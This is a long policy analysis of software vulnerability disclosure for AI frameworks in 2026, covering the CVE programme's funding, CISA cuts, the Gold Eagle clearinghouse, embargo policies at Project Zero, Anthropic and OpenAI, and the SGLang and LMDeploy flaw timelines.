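| Enriched records | NIST, and CISA for some records | Users would have only the details that the CNA supplied |
| Neutral coordination | CERT/CC and CISA | Researchers and maintainers would have to settle disputes and dates themselves |

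A large company could cope without these public services for a while. NVIDIA can publish its own bulletins, and GitHub assigns its own number to each advisory. But a project's maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory on GitHub, so the public services matter most when maintainers ignore a researcher's report.

Enriched records, which include severity scores and lists of affected products, have already become scarcer. In February 2024 NIST abruptly slowed its analysis of new flaws for the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), leaving thousands of records without these details. In April 2026 it stopped routinely analyzing lower-priority records. People could still refer to each flaw by its CVE number, but automated scanners had less information for finding it in a company's systems.

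### The near-lapse of the CVE contract

On 15 April 2025 MITRE, which runs the CVE programme under contract to CISA, warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. The warning leaked, and CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute. CISA later blamed contract administration, not a lack of money. That explanation offers little reassurance to people who rely on CVE identifiers, because an administrative mistake could also interrupt the service.

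Three alternatives appeared within weeks:

- Members of the CVE board announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit. They argued that a service used all over the world should not depend on one government.
- CIRCL, an incident-response centre in Luxembourg, introduced GCVE, a system in which organisations can assign numbers without a central office.
- ENISA opened the European Union Vulnerability Database in May 2025. An EU directive had required one since 2022, so the near-lapse did not cause it, though it made the database seem more urgent.

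None of these has replaced the CVE programme. The European database has its own numbers but draws heavily on CVE records, so it would need other sources if those stopped. GCVE could survive the loss of any one sponsor, but two organisations might give the same flaw different numbers. The CVE Foundation would have to raise money, and the most likely donors include companies whose software flaws the programme records.

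CISA was still the CVE programme's only sponsor in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads the CISA branch responsible for the programme, said its contracts and funding were "secure" but declined to give specifics. The 11-month extension should have ended in March, so CISA had presumably made a new arrangement by April.

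Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that another CISA official, Chris Butera, promised in September to sustain the programme "into the foreseeable future". Neither official gave a funding amount or an end date. The programme looks safer in December 2026 than it did in April 2025, but outsiders have only CISA's assurance that it will continue.

### Fewer people at CISA

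CISA lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, in 2025. Its disclosure team may not have shrunk as much, especially since Idaho National Laboratory handles part of the work, but the team had noticeably more open cases in August 2026 than a year earlier.

The cuts have also affected CISA's relationships. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration had ended an important mechanism for working with industry and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. Starks reported that some experts have asked whether another organisation should take over the CVE programme. A transfer would protect the programme from further cuts at CISA but would not restore the agency's capacity to handle individual reports.

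### Better records

More than 67,000 new CVE records had appeared in 2026 by mid-September, well above the total for 2025. That month CISA published a paper on the CVE programme's "Quality Era", which proposes improvements to governance, participation, technical infrastructure and the content of records.

The paper suggests ways to measure progress, such as how often CNAs correct records after publication. But it sets no targets or deadlines, as Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that CISA could already measure many of these things but did not publish the results. Without published current figures, it will be hard to tell later whether the records have improved.

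Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, objected that the paper ignored the CVE programme's biggest problem, which is that a growing share of new records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. A company might have SGLang inside a larger product without knowing it, and a scanner can find it much more reliably if the CVE record identifies the exact package.

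In August 2026, NIST also asked the public how to modernise its part of the system, the NVD. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system, not just the database.

### AI companies and the CVE programme

At a conference in April 2026, Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme. Johannes Kaspar Clos, a disclosure expert at ENISA, told Infosecurity Magazine that they would be welcome as CNAs. An AI company with this role could assign identifiers to flaws its models found in frameworks that have no CNA of their own, without waiting for MITRE or CISA. The maintainers would still have to fix the flaws.

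The programme held an online forum about AI and vulnerability discovery on 30 July. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), participants generally agreed that AI had increased their workload. Researchers were more positive about automation than open-source maintainers, who tended to report little reduction in manual work.

The organisers called the survey a beta test, and it probably under-represents volunteers. Nearly half the participants received or checked reports as part of their work, while many open-source developers never deal with the CVE programme directly.

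Two speakers addressed problems common among AI frameworks. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and in components of other software, where it may be unclear who should assign an identifier. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) of last resort then have to decide with incomplete information, and overloaded suppliers may not check the facts in time.

Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation wanted organisations that depend on open source to contribute patches, tools and expertise, and suggested placing security specialists inside open-source communities or the foundations that support them. For a project like SGLang, a specialist could be more useful than a better CVE record, because they could watch for private reports and pass them to the right developer.

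The forum did not commit anyone to pay for such specialists. Its follow-up actions were mostly a wider survey, a blog post and possible projects for working groups. Participants reached no clear consensus on larger changes to the programme.

### How Gold Eagle works

On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, especially those that AI tools find. Its stated purposes are to keep participants from duplicating work on the same software, to check and rank the flaws they report, and to get fixes to users faster.

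Gold Eagle's legal basis is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The order does not allow the clearinghouse to make anyone report or fix a flaw.

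It is less clear who runs Gold Eagle day to day. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes all three as managing it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not said at launch which agency would oversee daily operations.

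Officials have also described a report's path in different ways. At the launch, they presented VINCE as the way into Gold Eagle, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could use VINCE to submit a flaw. But in August, CISA described Gold Eagle as a filter that comes before an ordinary case. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle helps check reports and remove duplicates, and the reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE.

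These accounts are compatible if VINCE is used both to receive large batches of reports and to handle individual cases. A spokesperson for the institute that runs VINCE similarly told Cybersecurity Dive that software sorts the reports and passes the important ones to CERT/CC. But it is unclear how Gold Eagle's reports have reached CISA since the agency moved to VINCE-NT.

CISA says Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure work and does not replace it, so a researcher reporting a single flaw in an AI framework can still use the usual channels.

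Very little public evidence shows what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. A senior official told The Record that government and industry engineers were working on fixes and administrators were still building a way to share flaws without leaks. Neither account included figures, and no results appear to have come out by early December.

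### A law that may expire

Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some kinds of liability when they share information about cyber threats. The same senior official warned that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

Congress has renewed the cyber threat-sharing law only for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the law's protections to last until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, would not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

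Even with the law in force, some companies may hesitate to reveal flaws that have no fix. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that Gold Eagle offered little detail about how it would protect those who report voluntarily. A lapse in the law would probably affect CERT/CC's ordinary cases less, since CERT/CC coordinated disclosures long before the law existed.

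### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle's supporters expect it to help people who cannot keep up with new flaws on their own. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks small infrastructure operators such as local governments would benefit from shared information. A hospital or utility that runs an AI framework but has nobody to follow the framework's security advisories could benefit too.

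Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosure and runs the consultancy Luta Security, sees some value in the idea but doubts that it will work without more staff. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that finding bugs was never the bottleneck, noting that developers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs that Anthropic had reported. Some of those reports may have been recent, so the share eventually patched could be much higher.

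Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months. Gold Eagle could therefore make the service worse for researchers with ordinary cases if it competes with those cases for the same analysts. Automatic sorting would reduce this risk by removing duplicates, but someone would still have to contact maintainers and negotiate with them.

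Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, would prefer to rebuild CISA. Stamos argued that the private sector is already doing a good job and that Congress had given CISA the task of warning people about vulnerabilities. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard started the rival clearinghouse Athena, was more favourable and thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what they can do about them.

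### Can researchers trust it with an unpatched flaw?

Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. An attacker who broke in could learn about flaws in many projects at once. The Treasury's role adds to the concern. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported on 1 December that financial regulators had to defend their own security to Congress after a breach of a Treasury system. Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE, so a weakness in the Treasury's systems would not automatically expose reports sent to VINCE, but it could discourage companies from sending them.

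Researchers may also worry that the government will use their reports for spying. The NSA both protects US systems and collects foreign intelligence, and an unpatched flaw can be useful for either job. The agency kept one Windows flaw secret for years until someone stole its attack tool, which criminals then used in the 2017 WannaCry attack.

The law firm Steptoe (2026) describes the NSA's director as part of the clearinghouse, but the order requires the Treasury only to consult the Secretary of War through that director. The order does not forbid the NSA from using the flaws Gold Eagle receives. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so.

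Reports to CISA's disclosure programme are exempt from the government's process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. It would be reassuring if officials confirmed that reports to Gold Eagle are exempt too. They would also need to explain how they treat flaws that the clearinghouse discovers on its own, since the order requires it to look for vulnerabilities as well as receive reports.

This concern is more serious when an AI framework's maintainers don't respond, because its flaws stay useful to an intelligence agency for longer. CERT/CC limits the problem by usually publishing after 45 days. Researchers who are still worried can report to the maintainers directly or to a coordinator in another country.

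### Which changes would help with a silent project?

Most of the reforms would improve the public record of a flaw but would not make a maintainer answer:

| Change | Effect on records | Effect on an unresponsive AI project |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's plan for CVE quality | More complete and consistent, if CNAs follow it | None directly |
| A modernised NVD | Possibly faster or more useful analysis | None directly |
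| AI companies as CNAs | Quicker identifiers for flaws their models find | Little, unless they also supply patches |
| Security specialists in open-source projects | Better information from the project itself | Could get reports to the right developer |
| Gold Eagle | Fewer duplicates | Could offer a patch or warn users |
| More analysts at CERT/CC | Faster notes | More time to find and contact maintainers |

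Better records can still protect users. With a reliable record that gave the exact package name and the first safe version, SGLang's users would not have had to compare databases with conflicting information about which flaws had fixes.

Engineers working for Gold Eagle could write patches for frameworks whose maintainers have little time. AI tools are making patches easier to write. At the CVE forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-written fixes under discussion needed no human changes. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom cautioned that AI tools can find a real flaw and still suggest a weak fix.

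SGLang's maintainers did not use CERT/CC's patch, and Gold Eagle's engineers could not have added it to the official code either. The engineers might have helped more by finding a developer who could accept the patch, perhaps through one of the large companies that use SGLang.

Gold Eagle could be more useful for a framework that has formally stopped accepting changes, such as TorchServe. Cybersecurity Dive suggested that the clearinghouse could publicise patches that users write for unsupported versions of software.

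## How long should a flaw stay private?

An embargo gives maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. It also gives other people time to find the same flaw, and gives those who already know about it time to leak it. Ninety days has been a common compromise, but in November 2026 two organisations that report many flaws decided it was too long.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to write a fix and up to 30 more for users to install it. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), Silvanovich announced that the team now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

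The other was Anthropic, whose *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) will give maintainers 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. The main reason both organisations gave was that AI models make a second person more likely to find a flaw while the first is still waiting for a fix.

### The chance that someone else finds it

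A simple calculation illustrates when a shorter embargo helps. If other people find the flaw at a constant daily rate, r, the chance that at least one of them finds it within T days is 1 − e^(−rT). The table applies this formula to two invented groups of flaws.

| Length of embargo | If 10% are found again within 90 days | If 50% are found again within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3% | 21% |
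| 45 days | 5% | 29% |
| 60 days | 7% | 37% |
| 90 days | 10% | 50% |

Shortening the embargo from 90 days to 45 lowers the chance of rediscovery by about 5 percentage points in the first group and 21 in the second. The extra time for repairs probably outweighs the added risk of rediscovery when rediscovery is rare, but when it is common, a long embargo protects users much less than it seems to.

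There seems to be no published rediscovery rate for flaws in AI frameworks. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising but gives no figure. Two teams reported SGLang's broker flaw within 34 days of each other, but a single case is not enough to establish a rate.

A constant rate is also unrealistic. When a company releases a better model, many people may find the same flaw in the same week. The rate can also jump when someone publishes a similar flaw in another project, as Oligo did with unsafe unpickling in 2025. Across a large group of flaws, the average rate tends to fall over time because people find the easy ones first. Leaks, however, become more likely as more people learn about the flaw.

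The formula also treats a second honest researcher the same as an attacker. Only the attacker harms users directly, but if two researchers can find a flaw, an attacker probably can too.

### A model of how disclosures unfold

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed a way to measure how well coordinated disclosure works. Their model looks at the order of six events:

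- the maintainers learn of the flaw (V);
- a fix is ready (F);
- users install the fix (D);
- the public learns of the flaw (P);
- someone publishes a working exploit (X);
- attackers use the flaw (A).

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists the possible orders of six events. There are 720 ways to arrange six events, but maintainers have to know about a flaw before they can fix it, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist, which leaves 120 orders. Two further assumptions, that a published exploit immediately alerts the public and that public news immediately reaches the maintainers, reduce the number to 70.

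CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* sets out 12 preferences about which of two events should come first. Under nine of them, V, F and D should each come before P, X and A. Under two more, the public should learn of the flaw before anyone publishes an exploit and before anyone attacks. The last is that a published exploit is better before the first attack than after it, because attackers have a greater advantage when they use an exploit that defenders have never seen. This preference is not an argument for publishing exploits.

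In the best order (V-F-D-P-X-A), the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. This order satisfies all 12 preferences about which event should precede which. The worst order (A-X-P-V-F-D) satisfies none, because attacks, a public exploit and public awareness all come before the vendor learns of the flaw. Open-source projects can rarely achieve the best order, because most users learn that they need a fix only when the maintainers announce it.

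Good outcomes may be due to luck, so to estimate how often luck alone would produce them, the model treats all events that could happen next as equally likely. Users would then install a fix before the public heard of the flaw in only 1 case in 27 (3.7%). The maintainers would have to complete three steps in a row (learn of the flaw, prepare the fix and get it installed), each with a one-in-three chance of coming before both public news and a published exploit. But maintainers would learn of a flaw before attackers used it in 75% of cases, according to CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories*.

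Skill is whatever improvement on luck remains:

skill = (observed rate − rate expected from luck) ÷ (1 − rate expected from luck)

A score of 1 means the preferred order always occurs, and 0 means it occurs as often as it would by chance. Suppose a company learns of 70% of its flaws before attackers use them. Chance alone would produce that order 75% of the time, so the company's score is (0.70 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25, or −0.2, which is worse than chance.

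CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies the formula to Microsoft. In 2,610 of 2,694 cases between March 2017 and May 2020, the company had a fix ready before the public knew of the flaw. By luck alone, this would happen 11% of the time. Microsoft's average monthly score under the formula was 0.967.

The "skill" number reflects more than skill, because it also rises when attackers are few or slow. The assumption of equal chances is a convention, and real events may not match it. Microsoft is also a poor benchmark for AI frameworks, because it can prepare a fix in private code and send it to most customers automatically.

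### LMDeploy and the first attack

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is an open-source toolkit for running language models, including models that accept images. It fetched images from any web address in a user's request, even one inside the operator's own network, so an outsider could use the server to reach internal systems. The Hacker News (2026) credits the flaw's discovery to Igor Stepansky, who also found the first SGLang flaws.

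The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has an unusually complete timeline. Most of it comes from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), and the first two dates come from GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026) and Lutra Security's *LMDeploy Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via Vision-Language Image Loading* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February | Date of the code that the advisory lists as tested |
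| 23 March | GitHub reserves the CVE identifier |
| 18 April, 15:09 | An advisory appears on LMDeploy's own GitHub page |
| 20 April, 21:16 | The flaw appears in the National Vulnerability Database |
| 21 April, 15:04 | GitHub adds the advisory to its main database |
| 22 April, 03:35 | Sysdig sees the first attack, on a decoy server |

Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported that the attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. It counted from then because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search. But an attacker watching LMDeploy's page would have had about three and a half days. Sysdig also set up its decoy only after the main advisory appeared, so it could have missed earlier attacks on real servers.

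No exploit was public at the time. The advisory named the vulnerable file and the missing check, and Sysdig argues that this is enough for an AI model to write an exploit. Sysdig offers no direct evidence that this attacker used an AI model. LMDeploy's small following did not protect it; it had 7,798 stars on GitHub, less than a third of SGLang's total that month.

In the model's terms, the case went fairly well. The maintainers must have known of the flaw by 23 March, because GitHub assigns identifiers at maintainers' request. If the fixed version, 0.12.3, was available when they published their advisory, the order began V-F-P-A. The case then satisfies eight or nine of the 12 preferences, depending on whether users installed the fix before someone published an exploit.

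This score reflects the order of events but not their timing, a limit of the model that CERT/CC acknowledges. The score would be the same if the first attack had come six months later, against users who still had not updated. Some reports are also hard to classify under the model, such as those to SGLang that the maintainers may have received but never read.

A longer embargo would not have helped LMDeploy's users, because a fix already existed and the danger grew once the details were public. They needed to install the fix within hours or already have other protection in place, such as the limits Sysdig recommends on which addresses an inference server can contact.

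Maintainers could also publish the fix first and the details later, but Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how much this helps. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so delaying the details creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it shares full technical details, down from 45. The LMDeploy case does not resolve the disagreement, because the attacker could have worked from the advisory instead of the patch. Withholding details may slow down less capable attackers, but users shouldn't rely on it.

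### How long repairs take

Shorter deadlines work only if maintainers can meet them. SGLang's developers released a fix for the first critical flaws 60 days after Stepansky's report. LMDeploy's time from report to advisory was between 26 and 73 days, based on the dates in the table. Fixes for the MCP servers described earlier took just over five weeks on average.

A second LMDeploy flaw took at least 38 days to fix. According to OX Security's *Breaking News*, George Chen reported it privately on 12 June 2026 and published it on 18 July after getting no answer. The developers added a fix to the main code two days later, but had not yet released a version that included it. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* explains that the server checked the web address it was given but not any address it was then redirected to.

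Although publication seems to have prompted the repair, as it did with SGLang, the developers may already have been working on the problem without telling the person who reported it. MITRE's CVE record links to pull request 4734 and to Chen's public disclosure, issue 4761. GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so someone had probably opened the pull request before Chen went public.

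With a 30-day deadline, the SGLang flaws and the second LMDeploy flaw would have become public before a fix existed. Supporters of short deadlines expect maintainers to work faster when they have less time. That is plausible for a company that can move staff to security work, but there is little reason to expect it of volunteers who don't read the reports they receive.

### What AI-assisted discovery changes

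Researchers with AI tools send maintainers more reports of every kind. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. The industry's open letter for Akrites states that a search that used to take an expert weeks now takes a machine minutes.

Many other reports are worthless. In the InfraScope test, Claude Code reported more false alarms than real flaws, and someone has to check every report. Akrites also found in its first months that duplicates are common.

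These changes make both sides of the trade-off worse. Maintainers with a longer queue need more time for each fix, while duplicate reports suggest that flaws stay secret for less time. Changing the deadline can't solve both problems, but researchers can shorten the queue by checking their findings before reporting them.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them. SecurityWeek reports that the engineers also remove duplicates and develop patches. It counted more than 30 participating projects, including Python and the download tool cURL. Anthropic agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before it sends one project many findings.

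Anthropic's new deadlines will not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. This is fair to maintainers, who would otherwise have to disprove false reports before a deadline. But it also leaves real flaws without a deadline until someone at Anthropic reviews them, and an attacker with a similar model can find them before then.

Even reviewed reports can remain unpublished past their deadlines. Anthropic admits that some high and critical flaws have passed its existing 90-day limit without publication, and it is giving the affected maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero will instead make publication automatic. Its researchers used to negotiate with vendors over whether each flaw was fixed, which became unmanageable as the number of reports grew. They will still track fixes, but a fix will no longer affect the publication date.

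### OpenAI's plan after the PHP flaws

OpenAI proposed a different approach in October 2026, after a two-month effort to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, Zorz (2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and that Wiz independently found both.

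The participants tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) called much of the work a model of cooperation but reported that the process broke down at release. Companies rushed to install the patches, and many sites had gone offline as a precaution. Syed and Khan (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that Amazon's cloud division saw attempts to exploit the flaws before publication, but was unsure whether the attempts would have worked on real systems. Either a leak or another independent discovery could explain them.

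OpenAI's plan for similar cases has five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and write a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a workaround, for example, or a distributor might adapt the fix for an older version.
3. The group informs governments. For PHP, it contacted the White House, CISA and international partners.
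4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is released, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on whether it can protect others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it or slow repairs increase the danger to users. The plan sets no maximum embargo length, and OpenAI has asked for advice on how long such embargoes should last.

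The plan suits a flaw that affects many products, if the maintainers are active. It would have been difficult to use for SGLang, where nobody answered, so nobody could have led the first stage. More people also learn about the flaw at each later stage. That risk may be worth taking for PHP, where hosting companies can protect millions of sites at once, but it is harder to justify for a framework whose maintainers don't know who runs it.

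Red Hat's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) also argues that AI's speed cannot override the need for a process based on human judgement and trust. For example, choosing whom to warn early depends on who has kept secrets before. Red Hat has a stake in this question because it repackages open-source software and benefits from early notice. Human coordination also takes time; the PHP effort took two months even with well-funded companies involved.

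### Who should set the date?

The main proposals differ in who decides when the public hears:

| Approach | When the public hears | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deadline for every flaw (Project Zero) | After 90 days now, 30 by 2028 | Needs no negotiation | Can expose users before a fix exists |
| Shorter deadlines for severe flaws (Anthropic) | After 30 or 45 days, with exceptions | Puts the most harmful flaws first | People disagree about severity |
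| Timing led by maintainers (OpenAI) | When the fix and partners are ready | Users hear of the flaw and the fix together | Has no end date if nobody answers |
| Early notice of protections | Soon after maintainers fail to answer | Users can act before a fix exists | The notice may help attackers find the flaw |

Silvanovich rejects deadlines based on severity because a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a minor one. But severe flaws do more damage when attackers find them, which is a good reason to fix them first. The practical problem with severity-based deadlines is that people disagree about the scores, as when one SGLang developer thought CERT/CC's were exaggerated. A single deadline avoids that disagreement.

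The vendors that Project Zero consulted also warned that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose unfixed flaws, and that they might fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. Some vendors might also decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero is therefore reducing its deadline in steps. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

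Early notice is the most promising option when a project does not respond. In the disclosure system Syed and Khan propose, a person on call could approve an emergency notice with reduced technical detail, even before a patch existed. Their software accepted 25 valid requests and rejected 650 invalid ones, but they wrote all the test cases themselves. The test shows that the software follows its rules, but it does not show whether such notices prevent attacks.

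How much a notice reveals depends on the flaw. Users could have protected themselves from the flaw in SGLang's broker by keeping the server's internal connections off public networks. That advice is ordinary and reveals little, although attackers could still infer from it that SGLang was worth examining. The first LMDeploy flaw is harder to warn about safely because attacks arrive through the same kind of requests that customers send. Useful advice, such as turning off image input, would point attackers almost directly to the fault.

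If a project's maintainers don't reply, a coordinator could therefore warn users after about two weeks if general advice would protect them, and publish the details at CERT/CC's usual 45 days. Anthropic's new policy would fit this schedule, since the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30. If the only useful advice would reveal the flaw, the coordinator should usually wait for a fix or the deadline, unless attacks have already begun.
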